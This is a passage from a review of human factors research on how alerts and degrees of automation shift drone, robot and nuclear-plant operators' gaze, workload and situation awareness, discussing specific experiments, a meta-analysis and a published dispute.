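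If the alert instead marks targets in the video and halves the video's weight to 3, the map's share between alerts rises from 33% to 44%. But each alert also holds the operator's gaze on the video until the operator identifies the target. If alerts occupy a fraction f of the time, the map's overall share is 44% × (1 − f), which falls below the original 33% only when f is more than a quarter. If each alert takes six seconds, this requires more than one alert every 24 seconds.

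The break-even point is the weight that the alert removes divided by the original total, here 3 ÷ 12. If an operator partly distrusts the alert and lowers the video's weight only from 6 to 5, the break-even point is 1 ÷ 12, or about 8% of the time. A six-second alert every minute takes up 10% of the time, so this operator would give the map less attention than with no alerts.

The calculation overstates how much attention alerts take from the map, because operators without alerts also stop to identify the vehicles they find. Suppose an unaided operator finds 75% of the vehicles, an aided one finds 96%, and each vehicle takes the same time to identify. The map then gets less attention with alerts only if identification fills at least about 60% of the aided operator's time. False alarms reduce the attention left for the map, since each one takes time that an unaided operator would not have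 spent. The same alert can therefore free attention for the map in a quiet hour and reduce it in a busy one.

### Student pilots with an alert for system failures

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) made the comparison with an eye tracker and 39 student pilots, who flew a simulated drone along ten legs, the first for practice. At the end of each leg, the pilots inspected a target with a camera and answered a question about it. On the way, they searched the camera view for small camouflaged targets and watched gauges for system failures, which occurred ten times in all.

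*Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) describes an earlier version of the simulator. The camera view filled the top left of the screen, with a map below it, a message box in the middle of the bottom row and the gauges at bottom right. The camouflaged targets were so small that pilots could generally detect them only by looking straight at them. A failure began when one of four moving white bars drifted into a red zone, and lasted 30 seconds.

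The alert in the 2005 study was a sound that signalled a failure, and the pilots were divided into four groups. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. A third had a false-alarm-prone alert, which gave three false alarms, and the fourth had a miss-prone alert, which gave one. Wickens and colleagues describe both imperfect alerts as 60% reliable, but the false-alarm-prone alert signalled nine of the ten failures and the miss-prone alert signalled seven. They told the pilots which kind of error to expect, but not how often.

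| Performance | No alert | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged targets detected | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Response time to those targets | 6.05 s | 6.50 s | 7.64 s | 10.10 s |
| Failures detected, routine flight | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, routine flight | 7.19 s | 2.18 s | 3.02 s | 3.36 s |
| Failures detected, during target inspection | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
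| Response time, during target inspection | 11.46 s | 4.82 s | 23.28 s | 14.77 s |

The dwell shares come from routine flight, when the pilots could rely on the absence of an alert. The times to the first look at the gauges come from periods when they were busy inspecting a target. That time runs from the start of the failure for pilots without an alert and from the alert sound for the others.

| Gaze | No alert | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
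|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video window | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Map | 36.7% | 39.2% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Message box | 4.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Time to first look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The perfect alert freed attention. The gauges' share fell by more than half, from 13.0% to 5.7%, which is the best-supported of the gaze results. The video window's share rose from 50.0% to 58.7%, but the rise is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a rise and not a fall. The map's share did not change reliably. Wickens and colleagues think that the pilots kept up their attention to the map in every condition because it served their most important task, reaching the next target.

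The printed shares need some caution because each column adds up to between 104% and 111%. If each column is scaled to 100%, the video window gains about five points from the perfect alert instead of nearly nine, and the map's share is practically the same with and without the alert. Either way, the looks that the alert saved went mainly to the video, as the gauge alert example would suggest.

Although the pilots looked at the video more, they did not find more targets in it. Those without an alert detected 89% of the camouflaged targets, and those with the perfect alert detected 82%. This difference is not evidence of harm because, judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, most of the comparisons used only about 30 pilots, seven or eight to a group. The 89% detection rate without an alert also left little room for improvement. Still, the results do not show that freed attention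 improves the rest of the operator's work. The measurable gain was in the alerted task itself, where pilots responded to failures five to seven seconds sooner.

#### What the imperfect alerts did

Meyer's theory fits the results for the miss-prone alert. Pilots who had it looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alert (18.6% against 13.0%), and they looked at the video less than pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert. They also detected the fewest camouflaged targets, although the differences between the four groups could be due to chance. When the alert did sound, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with the perfect alert, so their compliance was intact even though they had lost their reliance on the alert.

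False alarms delayed the first look at the gauges, as the theory predicts. While inspecting a target, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alert. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert detected only 42% of the failures during these inspections, while pilots with no alert detected 92%.

Their responses came about 18 seconds later than with the perfect alert, but their first looks came only 11.5 seconds later. Wickens and colleagues attribute the remaining time to checking the gauges before responding. The scoring of missed failures could also explain it. In 2002, Wickens and Dixon entered 30 seconds as the response time for every failure that a pilot missed. If the later experiment followed the same rule, the many missed failures would raise the average response time even if pilots did no extra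 checking.

The theory does not explain one result. The false-alarm-prone alert signaled nine in ten failures, so pilots could have relied on its silence almost as much as on the perfect alert's. Yet they directed 11.3% of their looks at the gauges, about the same share as pilots with no alert. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots suspicious of the whole system. Only the perfect alert clearly reduced the need to watch the gauges, and few real alerts are perfect.

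The experiment's conditions also made it easier for alerts to free attention. The alert was a sound, which does not occupy the eyes, the gauges were the least important of the three tasks, and a failure took little time to judge. A coloured frame on live video has none of these advantages. Nobody asked the pilots what they knew about the scene. The closest measure was how often they pressed a key to repeat their instructions, which hardly varied with the alert's reliability.

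#### When pilots were absorbed in a target

The 2002 experiment suggests that alerts may not help during every task. Wickens and Dixon had 18 pilots fly one mission with every instruction and gauge reading on the screen and another with spoken instructions and a sound for each failure. The sounds improved the detection of failures when pilots were setting course and in routine flight. When pilots were circling and inspecting a target, the sounds made no significant difference to detection or response time. Wickens and Dixon suggest that the inspection absorbed the pilots so fully that they either did not notice the alarm or chose not to deal with it.

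In a third mission, a computer steered the drone after the pilot typed in the coordinates. Pilots again detected more failures while setting course and in routine flight, but not significantly more during inspection. Taking work away from them freed attention for the gauges mainly when they were not absorbed in a target.

The two experiments produced conflicting results for alarms during inspection. In the 2005 experiment, the perfect alert cut response times during inspection from 11.46 to 4.82 seconds. The 2002 experiment paired its sounds with spoken instructions, which may have contributed to the difference. Whatever the reason, an operator absorbed in an inspection may not hear an alarm and act on it.

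### Automated target recognition and changes on the map

None of this measured whether people with an aid learn more from the map. Parasuraman and colleagues measured that in their second experiment, in which 16 people aged 18 to 28 supervised a drone and a ground robot in twelve five-minute missions. Participants identified 20 targets per mission in the drone's view, restarted or rerouted the robot when it stopped, and answered radio calls addressed to them. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped two grid squares, and participants pressed the space bar if they noticed.

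In some missions, automated target recognition took over the drone task halfway through. In the "static" condition, it always came on at that point. In the "adaptive" condition, the software switched it on only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. This was meant to help participants when they needed it. Other adaptive systems use a critical event, a model of the operator or a physiological measure as the trigger.

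| Second half of the mission | No aid | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Before the halfway point, the three conditions did not differ in map changes noticed or questions answered, so the later differences are very likely due to the aid. Participants also acknowledged more of their radio calls when they had the aid. Relieving them of work in the video window helped them follow the map, and the effect was large. However, nobody recorded their gaze, so the experiment cannot show whether they looked at the map more often or took in more from each look.

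The map changes are better evidence than the awareness questions. The questions were yes-or-no, so someone guessing would get about half right. Participants without the aid scored 29.7%, which suggests that they left many questions unanswered. The missions continued during the questions, so part of the rise to 58.2% with the aid may have come from having more time to reply rather than knowing more. The unaided score is also surprisingly low compared with the first experiment, in which unaided participants answered about two-thirds of such questions correctly.

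The advantage of the adaptive aid over the static one is harder to explain. The share of map changes noticed was 15 percentage points higher with the adaptive aid, a relative gain of about 35%, although the paper also gives a figure of 54%. The adaptive software switched the aid on in 60 of 64 missions. In those missions, participants received the same aid at the same moment as in the static condition, so there was little adaptation that could have caused the difference. Parasuraman and colleagues got the same results when they excluded participants who had not received the aid.

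They also report that adaptive help narrowed the gap between operators. In one set of missions, 13 participants who scored below the threshold in the first half caught up with the three who had scored above it. The first-half scores were based on four map changes, so some of the three were probably lucky, and the gap would have narrowed without any help. A better test would give a comparison group the aid just as often, but at times unrelated to their performance.

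The experiment's relevance to alerts depends on what the aid did. In every condition, a white square in a yellow circle marked each target in the drone's view. Without the aid, participants had to zoom in on the marker, click on it and classify the target as enemy or unknown within six seconds. The aid identified the targets for them, but they still had to monitor its results and use them to choose a route for a platoon at the end of the mission.

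People in the "manual" condition therefore had an alert for every target, and they noticed fewer than a quarter of the map changes. Every condition had markers, so the low score cannot show that the markers did harm. The higher scores with the aid cannot show that alerts free attention, either. In terms of the invented example, the aid shortened how long each target held the operator's gaze by taking over a judgement that an alert leaves to the operator.

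## The view that the cost depends on how much work automation takes over

On the third account, the more of the operator's thinking a machine takes over, the more awareness the operator loses, because people come to understand a scene by working it out. To identify a vehicle, operators compare it with others they have seen, recall which street it came from and decide whether it matters. Operators who only check a machine's answer understand less, even after looking at the same windows for just as long, so the loss could be entirely absent from a record of their gaze.

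Researchers describe such an operator as "out of the loop." The danger is greatest when the automation fails and the operator has to take over. In the first minute after the software fails, an operator who has only watched it choose the ground robot's route may have to work out which streets are blocked and why the robot went around the market. An operator who had spent the morning choosing the route would already know this.

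Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach decisions. They varied how much of the decision the program made, then had it fail. After full automation, people took longer to make their own decisions and had lower situation awareness. They knew what was on the display (perception) but understood less of what it meant (comprehension). Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had switched from active to passive processing. People who had still made part of the decision themselves lost less situation awareness, which supported the common advice to choose a medium level of automation. However, the participants had only one task, so they could not use the effort they saved to study something else, as the operator of a drone and a robot can.

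### The stages of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages, according to which part of a person's work the machine does. At the workstation with two video windows, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Draws a frame around a vehicle that has started to move |
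| Analysing it | Labels the vehicle as an armed pickup |
| Choosing an action | Recommends sending the ground robot after it |
| Carrying out the action | Sends the robot |

Software can also do more or less within a stage. At the third stage, it might offer the operator three routes, choose one and wait for a veto, or choose one without asking. The degree of automation rises when software takes on later stages, does more within a stage, or both. Because this degree is a ranking rather than a quantity, some systems cannot be compared. For example, there is no way to say whether software that hides every harmless vehicle is more automated than software that shows everything and suggests three routes.

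A plain alert belongs to the first stage, at a low level, because it directs the operator's gaze without hiding anything. An alert that appears only around suspicious vehicles also automates some of the analysis, because the software must classify vehicles as suspicious or not.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 defence of that work, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the predicted effect of more automation to felling trees, where the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but make things worse when it fails, because the operator has lost awareness.

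Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, treating two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. P is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and Q is the number that differ in outcome. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and awareness is significantly lower at the highest degree than at the other two, which do not differ. Then C is 0, D is 2, P is 3 and Q is 2, so τ is −2/√6, or −0.82. Because τ measures only how consistently an outcome rises or falls with automation, it would be the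 same whether awareness had fallen by five points or fifty.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit for routine performance is the best supported of these results. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The average effect was only narrowly significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.049), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

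The researchers also defined awareness broadly. Besides using freeze probes and questionnaires, they counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of lost awareness. But an operator who knows the map well may still follow wrong advice out of trust, so some of the measured decline in awareness may reflect misplaced trust.

#### Where the costs appeared

The drawbacks seemed to be concentrated between the second and third stages, where automation goes from helping people understand the situation to choosing what to do. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the amount of work automated had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that people remember better what they have produced themselves, so choosing an action helps them keep track of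 the situation.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors co-wrote both. Three of the six measured awareness, which fell in one and did not change in the other two. The evidence for a boundary is therefore mainly about handling failures, and it is a reasonable guess that the boundary also applies to awareness.

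*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives some support for the boundary. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when a computer found and identified the target and they released the weapon themselves than when the system was fully automated. However, response speed does not measure what the pilots knew.

If the boundary is real, a plain alert should reduce the operator's awareness much less than a system that makes decisions. It might still reduce it somewhat, because the meta-analysis found no degree of automation low enough to bring benefits without any loss.

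This view also predicts that operators will mainly lose knowledge of the work that the machine has taken over. Their knowledge of everything else could improve, because they have more time for it. In Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser's experiment, for example, software that identified targets helped people notice changes on the map, but it might have left them knowing less about the targets. Two studies of the same aid could therefore reach opposite conclusions about "awareness" just because one tested knowledge of the map and the other tested knowledge of the targets.

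### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 pooled experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power plants, doubt that such results apply to complex workplaces. In an earlier exchange about levels of automation, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. If so, a result from a simple laboratory task might have little bearing on a control room, however often researchers repeat it.

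Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this view's predictions with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. They report that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

Eight crews each worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasingly automated software for following operating procedures. In the scenario, which Skraaning and Jamieson later described in more detail, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of them failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve to compensate. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown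 each set off the relief system again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

After the scenario, operators rated from 1 to 6 how important various plant readings had been. The researchers scored these ratings by whether they agreed with experts' judgement. The degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in the scores (p = 0.01).

#### Whether the right thing failed

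Wickens and colleagues object that the procedure software kept working when a valve failed. The lumberjack effect concerns people who have come to depend on a machine that then stops or gives wrong advice. If software that helps with faults is still working, more of it might well help people handle a fault better.

Skraaning and Jamieson responded in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that definitions of failure can be too narrow as well as too broad. They use aviation accidents to point out that automation often goes wrong because something it depends on, such as a sensor, has failed. Their argument is reasonable, because the stuck valve did leave the procedure software unable to continue, and an operator who has lost the software's help is unlikely to care which part broke. But operators probably notice more easily when the software stops than when it carries on with a wrong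 step, and the experiment did not test the second case.

#### Whether the ratings measured awareness

An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues argue that the importance ratings therefore missed the part of awareness that matters most in a failure and partly measured general knowledge of the plant.

The first half of this objection is strong because awareness, by the usual definition, starts with perceiving what is happening now, and the ratings did not measure that. The second half is weaker. Every crew worked under all four conditions, so general knowledge should have been about the same in each and cannot easily explain why the scores rose.

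Skraaning and Jamieson reply that process control has no sufficiently validated measure of awareness, and that they did not want to interrupt realistic work with freeze probes. They also say it is unfair to criticise their measure when the meta-analysis counted errors as lost awareness. Their criticism of the meta-analysis is fair, but it does not show that their own crews knew more about the state of the plant.

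The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning should have given this more weight. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that the operators may have reported these problems because they were unfamiliar with the software or disliked it. Since people's ratings of their own awareness seldom match probe results, these reports are weak evidence of a real loss of awareness.

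#### Sample size and later rounds

Eight crews is a small sample for showing that an effect is absent. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation brought the predicted benefit. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall*. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (statistical power of 0.94), but it could have missed a smaller one.

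The dispute resumed in 2024, when a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* carried 15 commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's article. According to their rejoinder, Endsley warned that hindsight could affect ratings made after the scenario, because operators might by then have worked out what had happened. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the crews had to deal with the stuck valve throughout and were not recalling an isolated event. The problem remains, because a crew that understood the fault only in the last few minutes could still have rated the readings correctly.

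Endsley also doubted the rise in awareness because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. Skraaning and Jamieson are right on this point. The intervals include differences between crews, but the test compares each crew with itself, so it can find a reliable difference even when the intervals overlap.

Other nuclear research found the opposite. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear power plants and found that high automation gave good performance and lower workload but reduced awareness. So the disagreement is not simply between laboratory research and power plant research.

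The meta-analysis covers many kinds of task, but it ranks very different systems on one scale, and its evidence on awareness is mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment is far more realistic, but it tested only software that works through a procedure, and it used an unusual measure of awareness. It gives good reason to doubt that more automation always lowers awareness, but it provides much less evidence about a coloured frame on live video, which leaves all the decisions to the operator.

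### A route-planning agent for a convoy

The convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues is closer to supervising drones and ground robots. While participants searched the video for targets, a software agent called RoboLeader took over different amounts of the convoy work. In the manual condition, participants kept the convoy's three vehicles the right distance apart by pausing and restarting them, and redrew the route when necessary. In the second condition, RoboLeader controlled the spacing. In the third, it also proposed new routes, which participants could accept or change.

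Every participant worked in all three conditions. The dwell shares below are percentages of the whole mission. The front video showed the view straight ahead of the operator's own vehicle.

| Measure | Manual | Automated spacing | Automated spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
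| Dwell share, map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Dwell share, front video | 26.3% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| Dwell share, robot's video | 5.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Dwell share, drone's video | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Participants found more targets when RoboLeader handled the spacing. When it also planned the routes, their workload fell further, but they did not find more targets. RoboLeader never marked targets in the video, so the improvement came from giving participants less other work to do.

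Wright and colleagues write in their discussion that RoboLeader improved awareness, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.427). Each mission had only five awareness questions, so the rise from 70.7% to 76.0% amounts to about a quarter of a question per person. Awareness showed no sign of falling when the software began to propose routes, although a loss would be expected there under the third account. Participants had to approve each route, which may have kept them involved, and RoboLeader never broke down and left them to take over.

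The share of dwell time on the map fell by half, and participants spent most of the freed time looking at the video. Much of this change is probably due to the spacing task, which gave participants in the manual condition an extra reason to look at the map. The two RoboLeader conditions make a more useful comparison because nobody had to manage the spacing in either. Dwell shares were almost the same in both, so handing over route planning barely changed where people looked.

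The number of fixations did not reliably indicate awareness either. Participants who made more fixations had significantly lower awareness scores when RoboLeader handled only the spacing (r = −0.44). They tended to have higher scores in the other two conditions (r = 0.31 and 0.33), but those correlations could be due to chance.

#### Who benefited

RoboLeader helped some people more than others, which the averages do not show. Wright and colleagues tested everyone's spatial orientation, the ability to imagine facing another way, and split the group in half by score. In the manual condition, the higher-scoring half answered 84.0% of the awareness questions correctly and the lower-scoring half 57.4%. With RoboLeader, the lower-scoring half nearly caught up, while the higher-scoring half did not benefit. This is easier to explain by freed attention than by lost understanding, since the people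 who found the work hardest had the most to gain from doing less of it.

Target detection gives the third account a little support. People in the lower-scoring half on one spatial test found more targets with each step in automation. The higher-scoring half did best when RoboLeader handled only the spacing, and got worse when it also planned the routes. Wright and colleagues suggest that skilled operators may disengage when a machine does too much. The pattern was significant (p = 0.030), but each half had only 15 people, and the pattern did not appear with a second spatial test, which involved comparing rotated cubes. The researchers also looked for differences by gaming experience and attentional control, and with so many comparisons, one or two are likely to be significant by chance.

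The evidence on attentional control, the ability to choose what to attend to and what to ignore, is weaker still. Wright and colleagues conclude that people who rated themselves highly on it benefited from more automation, while the others struggled throughout. They base this largely on pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. As automation increased, pupils shrank in the high-rated group but not in the low-rated group. But the difference between these trends was not significant (p = 0.106), and both groups' ratings of their own workload fell similarly.

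## Experiments with live video and maps, with and without alerts

The convoy experiment had no target alerts. The closest evidence on their effects comes mostly from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, where Tal Oron-Gilad and her colleagues studied how infantry soldiers use video from drones and ground robots. Their early experiments show how soldiers use two live views without an alert such as a yellow frame.

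### What a second video adds

In *Is more information better?*, Ronny Ophir-Arbelle, Oron-Gilad and two colleagues compared aerial video alone with aerial and ground video together. According to Hayadan's press account, *Comprehensive coverage*, the 30 participants were engineering students who had served at least three years in combat infantry. In the first scenario, the drone flew a fixed pattern without focusing on any target, and the researchers expected the ground robot to supply the close views. In the second, buildings hid much of a crowded district from the drone, and the robot was meant to show the hidden areas.

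The ground view improved identification in both scenarios but orientation only in the first. Hayadan reports that the robot contributed less in very dense areas, where its angle of view was limited. With both videos, participants found the task less mentally demanding. They also made fewer false reports, which suggests that the second video did more than make them readier to call a vehicle suspicious. Still, Oron-Gilad warned in Globes' *Research finds unmanned systems help soldiers on battlefield* against giving soldiers both kinds of video in every action, because the benefit depends on the combat scenario.

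Eye tracking confirmed that participants used both videos. The conference paper *Single versus dual video feed displays for dismounted soldiers* (2011), which probably describes the same 30 people, adds that they generally preferred the ground video and had few consistent scanning strategies. That makes the effect of an alert harder to predict. If soldiers scan differently, an alert on the ground video may draw one person's gaze from the aerial video and another's from somewhere else, and the average dwell shares would not show this.

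The map's role in the experiment is unclear. Hayadan mentions a soldier who receives both videos and a GPS map among the situations that interested the researchers, but the reported results compare only the videos. The patrol experiment in *Close Target Reconnaissance* is more informative because both groups had a route map on their display. The group that was slower with the robot's video also reported a higher workload, but its members were walking through a training town and had to divide their attention between the display and the street.

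Layout also affected performance in *Is more information better for dismounted soldiers?*, where 30 former infantry soldiers tried three ways of arranging the videos. They scored higher on identification and orientation with the two layouts that showed both videos at once. An alert that enlarged one video until it covered the other might therefore reduce the benefit to the soldier of having two.

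### The yellow rectangle, with and without an aerial view

The 2014 poster *Changes in operators’ attention allocation patterns due to the presence of alerts* describes almost exactly the experiment needed to answer the question. Forty soldiers looked for suspicious vehicles in four scenarios, either with no alerts or with yellow rectangles as alerts of high, medium or low reliability. The poster's abstract gives the method but not the findings, and there seems to be no fuller public report under that title, so the experiment can't be used as evidence for or against any of the three accounts.

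The researchers first examined alert reliability across all the scenarios. They then analyzed the scenarios with and without aerial video separately because, according to the abstract, their earlier work had shown that aerial video changes how people scan.

*Identification and orientation patterns relative to the type of information provided* (2022) reports results for that combination of aerial video and alerts. Ground operators carried out an intelligence-gathering mission with or without an aerial view, and the accuracy of the alerts varied. Because the design is so similar to the poster's, both may describe the same soldiers, and treating them as independent experiments would be unsafe.

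The 2022 paper scores the operators by sensitivity, which is how well they tell real targets from harmless events, and response bias, which is how readily they report something. The standard formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is bias, which is negative when the operator reports things readily and positive when the operator is cautious. H is the share of targets that the operator reports, and F is the share of harmless events that the operator wrongly reports. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

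Suppose a soldier without alerts reports 70% of suspicious vehicles and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.81 and a bias (c) of 0.38. With alerts, the soldier reports 85% and 22%. Sensitivity is still 1.81, but bias has fallen to −0.13, so the soldier finds more targets only by reporting more vehicles of both kinds. If false reports had stayed at 10%, sensitivity would have risen to 2.32, but the number of targets found would have been the same.

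Participants performed better with ground views. In the orientation task, the effect of alert accuracy depended on whether they also had the aerial view, and alerts helped them more when they had only ground views.

The alert helped operators orient themselves, which is a little surprising because a rectangle around a vehicle does not show where the street leads. It may have freed their attention for the surroundings. A simpler possibility is that it made operators look at the vehicle early enough to see where it went.

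The aerial view may have reduced the benefit of alerts because the two compete for attention. An alert's rectangle draws the eyes to one spot, while a wide view shows how streets, buildings and vehicles relate, which takes longer to work out. A soldier who keeps breaking off to check a marked vehicle may never learn the layout. Alternatively, the aerial view may have made the alert redundant, because it already showed vehicles arriving and leaving. Redundancy alone would not explain why participants did better with ground views, so competition, or simple overload from an extra window, seems more likely.

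The researchers recorded gaze, but the paper reports sensitivity and bias, so it doesn't show whether alerts drew operators' eyes away from the aerial video. The smaller benefit with the aerial view also doesn't mean that alerts did harm there, since they may still have helped a little.

This result is consistent with the 2013 experiment, in which a second video helped, if infantry soldiers benefit mainly from ground video. In 2013 the soldiers started with aerial video and gained a ground view, whereas in 2022 the aerial view was the addition.

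### Target cues across several drone videos

A US Air Force experiment found no benefit from alerts. Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009), in *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, had 18 people watch one, two or four simulated videos from small drones flying along city roads. Each five-minute video showed 250 parked vehicles, of which ten were targets. The targets were sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open, so participants had to identify them rather than just notice a vehicle.

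Six people had no cues. For the other twelve, software drew the corners of a magenta square around suspected targets. Its accuracy was high for six people and low for the other six.

| Measure | No cues | Low accuracy | High accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets cued | None | 60% | 90% |
| Harmless vehicles cued, out of 240 | None | 5 | 2 |
| Targets found, one video | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Targets found, two videos | 96.7% | 96.7% | 94.6% |
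| Targets found, four videos | 91.5% | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 26.8 | 29.4 | 33.4 |

People found fewer targets and had much more work when they watched more videos, but the cues made no significant difference to either. Carretta and colleagues suggest that the cues had little effect because the task was so easy that people hardly needed help, and because the cues were visual, so people still had to scan every video to see them. They recommend testing sound or touch cues instead.

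The first reason is convincing for one video, where nobody could improve much on 97.5%. Their experiments with real drone footage and no cues left far more room. In one experiment, 24 people found about 75% of the targets. Watching four videos instead of one did not lower that figure, but it raised the average number of false reports from 1.4 to 4.8. In another experiment, 16 people found 78% of the targets with one video and 68% with four, though the footage differed. Shrinking the windows did not affect how many targets people found, but with four videos it increased false reports from 1.9 to 3.3.

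With four simulated videos, cues could have improved performance somewhat, but the groups were too small to show whether they did. A rough 95% interval for the effect of high-accuracy cues, compared with no cues, runs from about five percentage points worse to five points better.

The report does not give separate results for cued and uncued targets, so the averages could also hide a trade-off between them. Across all the videos, people with high-accuracy cues found 94.4% of the targets. If they found every cued target, they must have found only 44% of the uncued ones. If they ignored the cues, they would have found about 94% of both kinds. Only the first pattern would strongly support the view that cues pull attention away from uncued targets. The results are clearer for people with low-accuracy cues, who must have found at least 86% of the uncued targets overall. Unreliable cues therefore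 did not make them overlook most of what the software missed.

### When experienced operators leave the map alone

In the Air Force experiment, people searched video without having to follow a map. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes studies in which experienced operators worked with both. Ten of them tracked a vehicle through a city using either one drone or a linked pair. They kept the vehicle visible and locked on 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with the single drone.

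Without being told to, operators often set one camera to a wide view and used the other to follow the target closely. They rarely used the map, which Porat and colleagues attribute to the small area of operation. No eye tracker measured this, so we don't know what share of their viewing time operators spent on the map. The wide video probably gave them much of what they would otherwise have looked for there. Rarely looking at a map is therefore poor evidence that an operator is lost, especially when another window shows the same streets.

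Drone pilots in Xu and colleagues' study also looked at the map when they needed it for something specific. They used it as a second overview alongside a three-dimensional scene, and one pilot turned to it when the scene did not show which way to rotate. The pilots used the status board mainly to respond to alerts.

The map becomes more important as the area grows. Porat and colleagues gave the same operators three drones, with three videos and a map on one screen, and asked them to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the end. In a later study, some operators with four videos neglected one of them.

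Some of the apparent benefit of alerts may be due to operators' inexperience. In another of these studies, six experienced operators had to report vehicles entering and leaving a building, a task much like that of the soldiers in the 2014 poster. Working alone with two drones and no alerts, they missed only 2% of exits and 4% of entrances. Alerts could hardly have improved their detection, although they might still have reduced the time the operators spent watching.

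#### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Porat and colleagues also tested alerts directly with five experienced operators who monitored the health and routes of several drones. At first, the operators compared readings with a paper checklist and took an average of three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route. With an alert for route deviations, they noticed in five seconds.

The researchers introduced the alert together with a status icon for each drone on the map, which gave operators another reason to look there. The same five people tested every version of the display, so they had more practice by the time they used the alert. But practice probably explains little of the gain, because the time had stayed at about three minutes through the earlier versions.

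Indicators that marked readings as normal, borderline or faulty had a similar effect on faults. Operators noticed most faults early, after five seconds on average, but still took about 13 minutes to find the cause. That time fell below five minutes in 95% of cases only when the researchers added graphs of how each reading had changed. The indicators helped operators perceive faults but did little to help them understand what was wrong. Understanding the faults also took attention, and with the graphs operators could supervise only about 10 drones, compared with 15 to 17 before.

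### Alerts on the map itself

Unlike the studies above, *Automated Feedback and Situation Awareness in Net-Centric C3* (Barnett and Ross, 2008) used a freeze probe. In two experiments, soldiers and students watched a simulated US Army battle map for events such as a unit approaching a minefield, a report of enemy forces or a new friendly unit. In one session, a tone and a text box announced each event, and the other session had no alerts. Every five minutes, the researchers paused the simulation and asked questions such as how many friendly units were on the map and which objective the commander's unit was heading for.

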